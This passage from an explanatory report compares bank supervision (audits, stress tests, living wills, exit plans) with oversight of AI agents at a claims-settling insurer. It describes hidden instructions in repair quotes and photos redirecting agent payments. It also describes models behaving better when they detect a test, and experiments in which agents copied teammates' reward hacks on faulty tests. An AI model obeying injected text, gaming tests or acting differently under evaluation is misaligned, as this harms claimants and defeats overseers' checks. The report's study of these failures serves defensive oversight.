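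The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have reached the same overall verdict on risk while trusting one of the main safeguards too much. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

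A second review, in November, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", which was defensible but hid how close the judgement was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Using this and other unpublished data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

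Evaluators can also see evidence that they are not allowed to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, even though METR's evaluators had worked inside the company. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

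Redaction mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Bank supervisors publish even less than METR does, but their secrecy is easier to accept because a supervisor who finds something alarming in a confidential file can order the bank to fix it. METR can only tell the public, and it needs the company's permission to use much of its best evidence.

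### How much an audit can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far to trust an audit of a leading AI developer. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, which the proposal describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how it manages risk. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so no AI auditor can currently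 promise to catch something like Repo 105.

A label of this kind would have made METR's October review easier to interpret. METR calls the review relatively lightweight, and it falls short of AAL-2 because the reviewers, though independent and expert, worked only from the company's own document.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, much as a material change could void the deployment record that Hsu and colleagues propose. The auditing proposal combines periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated monitoring of settings that can change overnight.

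The assurance levels are for model developers, and much of the evidence exists only inside those companies. The insurer's examiners have an advantage because they can check the agents' payments against bank records that the insurer does not control.

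## Stress tests for banks and for AI agents

Even a complete set of records shows only what a firm's agents have already done. A stress test deals with situations that have not happened yet, such as a deep recession. These tests have a mixed history. One helped restore confidence in American banks in 2009, but two mortgage companies passed another for six years until they needed $187.5 billion of public money.

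### The steps of a bank stress test

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors began stress-testing the country's 19 largest banking companies at the same time. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists carried out the tests, according to the Fed chairman's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009).

They started with two scenarios. One followed the usual economic forecasts of the time, and the other assumed a deeper and longer recession. They then collected data from each bank about its loans, such as when and where it had made them and to what kind of borrower.

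The next step was the loss model, which turns a scenario into losses. For the worse scenario, supervisors suggested two-year loss rates of 3% to 4% on banks' safest mortgages and 18% to 20% on their credit card loans. A bank could use different rates if it had evidence for them. Supervisors checked the banks' estimates against their own benchmarks and decided the final figures.

The losses then came out of capital. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $8 billion of capital. In the bad scenario it loses $9 billion on its loans and earns $4 billion from the rest of its business, which leaves $3 billion of capital, or 3% of its loans. If the target is 4%, the bank is $1 billion short. The real targets worked similarly but gave risky assets more weight than safe ones.

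*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the worse scenario. They would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, a higher share than American banks lost in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks were short of capital by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, other capital measures and good early earnings had cut the shortfall to about $75 billion by the time the Fed published the results in May.

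The last step is to make banks act on the result. The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan to fill the gap and six months to carry it out. The Federal Reserve reported that by November they had added more than $77 billion of common equity.

### Why investors believed the 2009 results

Announcing that a bank has a large shortfall could start a run, which gives supervisors a reason to go easy on banks in a public test. Judge argues in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that supervisors could be rigorous in 2009 because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion. If a bank failed the test and could not raise money from investors, the Treasury could supply it.

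The test also gave investors new information. They already had a good idea of which banks were weak but did not know how weak, as Judge explains in *Stress Testing During Times of War* (2020). The Fed published enough detail for them to check its reasoning. But this was a single case, and the test can't be credited with all of the recovery, because the government had put large sums into the banks before the test began.

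European authorities tried something similar in 2010, with 91 banks in 20 countries. According to Judge, markets barely reacted, and several banks that had passed later got into trouble. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July, for example, and the country needed an international bailout in November, largely because of its banks. In 2011 the authorities tested 90 banks and found eight short of capital, by only €2.5 billion in total. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed comfortably that July but needed a government rescue in October after running short of funding, which a test of capital does not measure.

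Europe had no common fund that could put capital into failing banks, so these cases fit Judge's argument. But the European tests also had weaker scenarios, which a fund alone would not have fixed.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

In 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. From 2002 their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to set how much capital they needed. Both companies passed easily in all 24 quarters that the test was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent.

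In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The supervisor had estimated its loss model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted.

The scenario was also too mild. It had house prices falling by 11%, whereas they fell by almost 18%. Worse, it had prices rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to go bad. The test also ignored future lending, yet more than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

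With fresh data and borrowers' credit scores, the model would have shown a shortage of capital about a year before the collapse. If it had also used the actual fall in house prices, it would have shown the shortage almost two years before. That result depends on hindsight, and Frame and colleagues do not blame the supervisor for failing to predict the worst housing slump on record. A scenario harsh enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saves. They criticize the supervisor more for leaving the model unchanged while lending standards changed.

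### How much to tell the firms in advance

The law required the supervisor to publish its test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, so the supervisor published every equation. Frame and colleagues think this made the model cumbersome to change and turned the test into a compliance exercise. The companies could see which risks the model missed and were free to take them. But the test might have failed even if the model had been secret, because the companies had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled the supervisor's budget.

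After 2009 the Fed published its scenarios each year but kept much of its loss models private. The secrecy made it harder for banks to arrange their business around the test, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the calculations that set banks' capital requirements. Banks complained that these requirements jumped from year to year for reasons they could not see, and their trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024.

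On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to ask for public comments on its stress test scenarios and models each year and to average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Consultation seems to have had some effect already, since two provisions in the final version came from public comments, according to Campbell's *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (2026).

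The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Michael Barr cast the only vote against, warning that the changes would weaken the tests and therefore the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the tests are becoming too hollow to use for setting capital requirements. Appel would use them as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

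Averaging makes a bank's requirement lag when its risk jumps. If its projected losses rise from 3% of its assets one year to 5% the next, the requirement will reflect only 4%. In the June 2026 test, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any year's test since a 2020 reform, Campbell reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). That could mean stronger banks or a gentler test, so the results do not settle whether the tests have become too easy.

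The 2009 test suggests that the timing of disclosure matters more than disclosure itself. The Fed published its method that April, but it tested the loans banks had held at the end of the previous December, so banks could not adjust their loans to suit the method. An examiner of AI agents could do much the same by announcing the kinds of danger and the pass marks before the test, publishing the exact cases afterwards, and writing new cases for the next test.

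### A stress test for the insurer's agents

Bank supervisors can't stage a recession, so they need a model to estimate the losses one would cause. For the insurer whose AI agents settle storm claims, examiners could run a more direct test, using the real agents in a copy of the insurer's systems and sending payments to a dummy bank. They should build the test cases from real past claims and change as little as possible, because some models behave better when they detect a test.

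The pass marks in this table are illustrative. A regulator would have to set them publicly, after looking at how human adjusters perform.

| Scenario | What examiners do | What they measure | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Cut off the model for three days | How long claimants wait | Urgent claims wait more than 48 hours |
| Faulty update | Swap in a version that overpays on one claim in ten | Money lost before staff notice and restore the old version | Losses above $500,000 |
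| Poisoned inputs | Hide instructions in repair quotes and photographs | Payments sent where the hidden text directs | Any payment to an unapproved account |
| Mass manipulation | Send 10,000 claims that use the same persuasive false story | Total paid before a control stops it | More than $1 million paid |
| Surge in demand | Triple the number of claims | Wrong payments, wrong refusals, and time spent on each human approval | Error rate doubles, or staff approve claims without reading them |

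The loss from the faulty update depends heavily on how quickly staff notice it. If the agents settle 2,000 claims a day and overpay on 10% of them by $1,000 each, the insurer loses $200,000 a day. It loses $1 million if staff take five days to notice, and $3 million if a hurricane has tripled the number of claims. An insurer that failed the test could speed up detection cheaply by having an adjuster recheck 50 random claims each day, which would give a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one overpayment on the first day.

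A bank that does badly in a stress test usually has to hold more capital. For the insurer, the remedy should match the weakness. If hidden text can redirect a payment, examiners should require the insurer to switch off the agents' tool for changing bank details that day. If staff stop reading claims during a surge, the insurer could lower the agents' payment limit until it has trained more adjusters. In either case, the insurer would have to pass a new test before restoring the agents' powers, and it should repeat the relevant parts of the test after any material change to the model or its tools.

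Judge's point about public money applies here too. If the only possible response to a failed test were to stop paying storm victims, examiners would be reluctant to fail an insurer. They need a fallback, such as trained adjusters on standby or an earlier version of the model, and the insurer needs a plan for withdrawing its agents. Examiners should also test several insurers together, because ten insurers might each pass the outage test by planning to hire the same 200 temporary adjusters.

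### Starting from the failure

An ordinary stress test covers only scenarios that somebody thought of. In 2022 the Fed's severe scenario had interest rates close to zero, so even if the Fed had tested SVB that year, it would probably have missed the danger of rising rates. A reverse stress test instead starts from a failure and searches for whatever could cause it.

Suppose the failure is that the insurer's agents wrongly pay out $50 million in one night. They would need to make at least 1,000 wrong payments at the temporary limit of $50,000, with no limit on the total. The cause could be a bad update, a fraud ring or something nobody has imagined. A cap of $2 million a night, which only a senior manager could raise, would prevent the loss whatever the cause. It would also delay honest claims after a hurricane, so the manager would have to be available at night.

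Nagaraj and Lee, in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), argue that reverse tests suit AI agents especially well because nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They also adapt the standard formula for a bank's expected loss on a loan:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

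If a borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting on $1 million and the bank would recover 60%, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $1 million = $8,000. The version for agents is:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity accounts for how likely people are to notice the harm in time and reverse it. If the insurer notices 80% of wrong payments and recovers 75% of those, it gets back 60% of the money, much as the bank does. Blast radius is how much the action can reach, for example, how many customer accounts the agent can change.

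The three factors tend to get worse together. An attacker makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence and gains access to more accounts at the same time. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, multiplying the three averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true expected loss was $1,775. Attacks affected 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The inputs are invented, so the simulation illustrates how the error arises but doesn't estimate how large it would be at a real firm.

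### Whether AI companies could hold something like capital

Capital can absorb a bank's losses because both are money. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why AI agents have no real equivalent. First, harms such as a leaked photograph and a wrongly refused claim have no common unit. Second, safeguards are not interchangeable, since spare hours of human review cannot be used to reverse a payment. Third, some harm is permanent, so no reserve can undo it.

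They also prove that, for irreversible harm, no amount of detection or repair can replace prevention. The proof assumes that human review cannot stop the irreversible action. At the insurer, human review often could stop it, because an adjuster can reject a payment before it goes out. The result is a good reason to put checks before the action, but not to dismiss human review. In another of their simulations, which did not make that assumption, review stopped most catastrophic actions but still let through about 660 in a million sessions.

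Ordinary capital requirements would work well enough for wrong payments. If a stress test shows that the insurer could lose $3 million, its regulator could require it to hold $3 million more in capital, which would also give its owners a reason to lower the agents' limits. The extra capital would not help claimants whom the agents wrongly refuse.

Mehta, in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), proposes a buffer made of safety work. Developers whose internal AI systems look riskier would have to do more testing, get more independent audits and accept tighter restrictions. Three scores would decide how much. The main one is effective compute-at-risk:

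training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. The second score counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and those with deeper access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta works through an invented research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. With autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15, it scores 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The rule uses these upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on it, but only 588 count after weighting, which is below the minimum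 of 1,000. Its consistency score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to stop the agent from writing to production systems until an independent audit.

Penalising secrecy in this way is a good idea, but the scores would be hard to measure. A company can count its training computation fairly well, but autonomy and reach are matters of judgement. At the lower end of Mehta's ranges, the same agent would score only about a quarter as much. Autonomy and reach are also measured relative to other agents, so an agent's score could fall just because a rival released a more autonomous one. Hours of testing are easy to count, but they measure effort rather than safety. The weights are placeholders, and the consistency score depends on a fixed set of tests, which models may learn to recognise.

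Mehta admits most of this, calling the scores estimates and warning that they could give false assurance. Mehta also expects companies to game the scores, as banks did with their risk models, and suggests a standard method as a minimum. A regulator should not base binding requirements on the scores until a pilot shows that trained evaluators score the same system similarly. For a deployer like the insurer, the amount its agents can pay out without approval remains a simpler measure.

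### When ten insurers share one model

Suppose ten insurers use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more insurers fail in the same month is

∑ₖ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000000024,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* insurers out of ten. That is about 2.4 in 100 million. If all ten use one model that fails as a whole, the chance is 1 in 100, more than 400,000 times as high. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a month in both cases, so an examiner who looked at one insurer at a time would see no difference.

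| Models in use | Chance that any insurer fails | Chance that five or more fail | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, one insurer each | 9.6% | 2.4 in 100 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Five, two insurers each | 4.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two, five insurers each | 2.0% | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One, shared by all | 1.0% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The shared model makes most months look safer. There is a 30% chance of ten years without a failure, which regulators might take as proof that the arrangement works. Splitting the insurers between two models makes it twice as likely that five fail together but 100 times less likely that all ten do. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many failed insurers' claims the others can take over.

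Real cases fall between these extremes. Insurers that use the same model have different tools and limits, so a fault may hurt only some of them. Models from different developers may share weaknesses because they were trained on similar data. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion with a more detailed simulation of financial losses. The buffer needed per agent was $153 when 256 agents failed independently and $782 when they shared a model. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. That could mean giving up the best model, so a regulator should first find out how concentrated the market is and how quickly insurers can switch models.

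### Faults that spread from agent to agent

Using different models helps less if agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, and they could pass that test only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade.

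Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated, perhaps because they could still learn how from the record.

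Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning.

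The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The network experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model, so they do not show how far cheating would spread through a group of different models. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In real incidents, agents that come across another agent's cheat may already be looking for a way to cheat. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is unclear how strongly bad behaviour spread in recent cases.

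Even so, the experiments are strong evidence that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a group. The insurer's stress test should include such a case. If the claims agents can look up past settlements, examiners could plant one improper payment marked as approved and count how many later claims the agents settle the same way. If the agents copy it, the insurer should delete bad settlements from the shared record instead of just marking them as rejected. If several insurers' agents consult the same industry database, examiners should run the test across all of them, because one bad entry could affect even insurers that use different models.

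## Living wills for banks and for companies that depend on AI agents

If the insurer's agents do badly enough in a stress test, examiners may order the insurer to switch them off, and somebody else will then have to settle the claims. Bank supervisors face a similar but larger problem when they have to close a big bank, so after the 2008 crisis Congress made the largest banks plan for their own failure.

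### What a living will contains

A bank's living will has to show how the bank could go through bankruptcy without a public bailout or serious damage to the financial system. The bank first lists its critical services, such as processing payments for other banks, and then works out which of its legal entities provide each one. A large bank consists of hundreds or thousands of companies, and an obscure one may employ the staff or own the software that the rest need.

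The funding section estimates how much cash and capital each important entity would need during the failure, and where it would come from. The bank must also review its contracts, since many allow the other side to cancel if the parent company goes bankrupt. The plan specifies who decides to start the process and when, because if directors wait too long, the bank may already have spent the cash the plan depends on.

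The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans together and grade any weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) defines a "shortcoming" as a weakness that raises questions about the plan's feasibility, and a "deficiency" as one that could undermine that feasibility. When the agencies disagree, the milder grade counts. If a bank doesn't fix a deficiency, they can jointly raise its capital requirements or restrict its growth. After two more years they can make it sell businesses, according to The Clearing House (2014), a bank trade group.

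### Twelve years of reviews

In August 2014 the agencies criticised the plans of 11 large banks. Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Release Joint Statement on Second Round Resolution Plans* lists two common faults. The banks had made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave, and they had not identified or made the structural changes needed for an orderly failure. The FDIC's board called the plans not credible. The Federal Reserve (2014) found "important shortcomings" but did not make the same finding, so the formal penalties could not begin.

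In *Wall Street’s Biggest Banks Purposefully Flunk ‘Living Will’ Test* (2014), the advocacy group Better Markets accused the banks of failing deliberately to keep the prospect of a bailout. The bad plans alone do not prove that motive, but the banks do have an incentive, because investors accept lower returns from a bank they expect the government to rescue.

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected five of the eight largest banks' plans, those of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They disagreed about two others. Only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's plan, and only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016). Both agencies applied the same legal standard to the same documents, so "credible"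 evidently leaves a lot to judgement. The Government Accountability Office had just warned that keeping the assessment framework secret could undermine confidence in the plans, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*.

Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Statement on Resolution Plans* (2016) pointed out that more than five years after the law passed, five banks still had not shown that they could go bankrupt at an acceptable cost to the public. But the reviews had consequences. That December the agencies decided that Wells Fargo had not fixed two of its deficiencies, and barred it from setting up foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank had corrected the deficiencies.

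By 2024 regulators had narrower complaints. They found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to unwind derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Quartz reported that the weaknesses appeared when regulators gave the banks different inputs and scenarios. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered it a shortcoming, so it counted only as a shortcoming.

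In May 2026 the agencies announced that they had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The plans may well have improved after so many rounds of criticism. But the agencies were relaxing other parts of supervision at the time, so the clean result is weaker evidence that the plans are sound than it would have been in 2016.

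### Whether the plans changed the banks

*Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), a New York Fed paper by Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina, estimates how living wills affected banks' funding costs. It compares banks that had to write them with a weighted mix of other firms chosen to resemble those banks before the requirement. The requirement raised the banks' annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about a tenth of their funding costs. The effect was larger at the banks that mattered most to the financial system. Most of the increase came from the cost of equity, and the cost of deposits did not measurably change.

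This is what one would expect if investors had become less confident of a bailout. But large banks also faced stress tests and tougher capital rules in those years, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of living wills from those of the other reforms.

Evidence on structure is less direct. Large American banking groups cut their number of legal entities after the crisis, which should make them easier to wind down, but they also had tax and cost reasons to do so. A bank with fewer entities could still be impossible to close over a weekend.

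### The plan that Switzerland did not use

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, lost deposits heavily in late 2022 and again in March 2023. On Sunday 19 March, the authorities announced that its rival UBS would take it over with the help of public guarantees and central bank loans. They did not use the plan they had prepared, which would have wiped out Credit Suisse's shareholders and turned tens of billions of francs of its bonds into new shares, so that the bank could open on Monday with fresh capital.

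Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, said afterwards that the plan had been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. In October 2023 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. The board also identified unsolved problems, including how to lend enough public money to a bank in that position and how to convert its bonds without breaching US securities law.

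Critics concluded that governments will not use these plans on a global bank in a crisis. One case can't establish that, especially since the officials had a willing buyer. Still, Keller-Sutter herself said that a bank of this kind could not simply be wound up under the plan. The work had some value, because the authorities had an alternative ready if UBS withdrew.

No government had tried such a plan on a bank of that size, and there was no safe way to rehearse one. An insurer has a big advantage because it can switch off its agents on a quiet day and see what happens.

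### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, among them Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few organisations could use.

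The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, the script received an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

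The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which weaker models could also find.

The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, although the order covered foreigners from every country. It also casts doubt on whether answering a customer's question exports the model, because the customer never receives the model. Commerce could respond that rivals can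 copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible but wants Congress to set standards and define a process.

Customers that could fall back on another model seem to have coped. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant and kept offering other Claude models. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports that the software vendor moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 automatically, with no downtime, and left them on the older model until customers chose to switch back. This doesn't show that the agents did their work equally well.

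Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5. It had Canadian developers and had built its work around the model, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company asking a court for urgent help has an incentive to describe the damage in strong terms. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

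This was a mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so most customers could return to what they had used the week before, and Anthropic's other models kept running. An order covering every model from one developer would have left many customers without a fallback. Renting Fable 5 through another company would not have helped, because Anthropic also had to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

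### Why a kill switch is not enough

The Commerce order worked well as a kill switch, but it did not provide for the customers. Companies can also buy kill switches for their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and block the agent's credentials.

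Suppose one of the insurer's agents has told the bank to pay a customer $4,000 but has not yet marked the claim as paid when an operator stops the agents. An adjuster then sees what looks like an unpaid claim and pays it again. Another agent may have just replaced a customer's bank details but not yet confirmed them, so the next payment goes to a stranger. Across thousands of open claims, these unfinished tasks could cost more than the fault that made the insurer stop the agents.

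A withdrawal plan therefore has to cover several things besides the switch.

| Part of the plan | What the insurer has to settle | How examiners could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which agents it has, what they can do, and who answers for each | Compare the list with the credentials that are active |
| Model supplier | Which agents stop if one developer cuts off access | Block that developer in a copy of the system and see what breaks |
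| Credentials | Who can revoke them, and in what order | Revoke them, then attempt a payment |
| Half-done transactions | Which to finish and which to reverse | Stop the agents mid-claim and compare the insurer's records with the bank's |
| Fallback model | Which claims it may settle, and up to what amount | Run last month's claims through it |
| Handover to people | Who takes which claims, and in what order | Switch the agents off for a day |
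| Logs | Where to keep copies that survive the shutdown | Retrieve an old claim without the developer's help |

The inventory is harder than it looks because agents can reach a model indirectly, through software that the insurer bought from someone else. After the Fable order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to check model aliases and automatic routing, and to record when access stopped and which model replaced it. It also advised them to find out, before switching, whether a substitute needed its own validation.

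In a planned withdrawal, the insurer would stop giving the agents new claims, let them finish the step they were on, and then revoke their credentials. If it suspected fraud or a faulty update, it should revoke the payment credentials first, even though the clean-up would be harder. People would then have to review every open claim, because an agent that has been overpaying should not complete its remaining payments. Giving each payment a unique reference number would let the bank reject duplicates.

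### How many claims people could take over

Suppose the insurer has grown until its agents settle 20,000 claims a day. It has 200 trained staff who can each handle 40. If the model becomes unavailable, the backlog is

days × (claims per day − staff × claims each − claims settled by a fallback model).

With no fallback, staff settle 8,000 claims a day during an outage and 12,000 go unserved. After five days, the backlog is 60,000 claims. Once the agents return and take all new claims, the staff would need seven and a half days to clear it. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 full days. An outage that long would leave a backlog of 216,000 claims, which the same staff would need 27 days to clear.

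The insurer could close the gap with 300 more adjusters. At $80,000 a year each, they would cost $24 million, and most of the time they would have little to do. Managers might instead ask the existing staff to handle 100 claims a day each, which in theory would clear every claim. But the time for each claim would fall from 12 minutes to less than five in an eight-hour day, and staff might start approving claims without reading them.

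Sorting the claims by urgency would help immediately. If one in ten is urgent, such as a claim from a family that cannot live in its home, staff could settle all 2,000 urgent claims the same day and still have time for 6,000 others. The insurer could then keep urgent claims within the outage test's 48-hour limit even as its total backlog grew.

A fallback model would reduce the backlog. Suppose an older model can settle 10,000 simple claims a day, and checking its work takes a quarter of the staff's time. Staff would settle 6,000 in their remaining time, so the backlog would grow by 4,000 claims a day and reach 20,000 after five days. The fallback should come from a different developer, though this means paying to test and maintain a model that the insurer hopes never to use. If ten insurers all name the same second developer, each should also have a contract that reserves capacity. *AI Agents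 in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats this kind of concentrated infrastructure as one of the main ways agents could affect the financial system, although its model is theoretical.

Staff also lose practice. Adjusters who have handled only unusual claims for two years may not manage 40 ordinary ones a day, so the insurer should base its plan on the number they processed in the last drill.

### What European law already requires

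The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For any service that supports a critical or important function, they also need an exit strategy that covers the supplier's failure or a decline in its service. They must document the exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house.

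An insurer in Germany that rents a model to settle claims would almost certainly have to meet these requirements, and much of the withdrawal plan would therefore need no new law. DORA also requires backups and checks on data after a disruption. But it was not written with agents in mind, and it does not specify what an insurer should do with a payment that an agent has half completed.

The Fable case also exposes a weakness in the transition periods that DORA requires in contracts for critical services, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. A transition period helps if the supplier raises its prices or is slowly going out of business. It would not have helped in June, because a contract cannot oblige a developer to disobey a government order. British bank supervisors ask firms to plan separately for a "stressed exit", in which the supplier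 suddenly fails. An insurer that depends on agents should likewise plan for an exit with no notice.

Each firm's exit plan also covers only that firm. The EU has begun joint oversight of the most important technology suppliers, but an authority that may order a model's withdrawal also needs to know who depends on that model. If insurers filed their inventories with their supervisors, the authority could see that a model was settling storm claims in the week after a hurricane. Unless the danger was immediate, the authority could then give those insurers a few days to hand the claims to people.

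## Supervisory colleges and cross-border oversight of AI agents

When the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, customers in other countries lost the model too. Bank supervisors are familiar with this problem, because one country's decision about an international bank often hurts people in another. A home supervisor, in the parent company's country, oversees the whole banking group. A host supervisor oversees the local operation in each of the other countries where the bank does business.

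### Why supervisors keep bad news from one another

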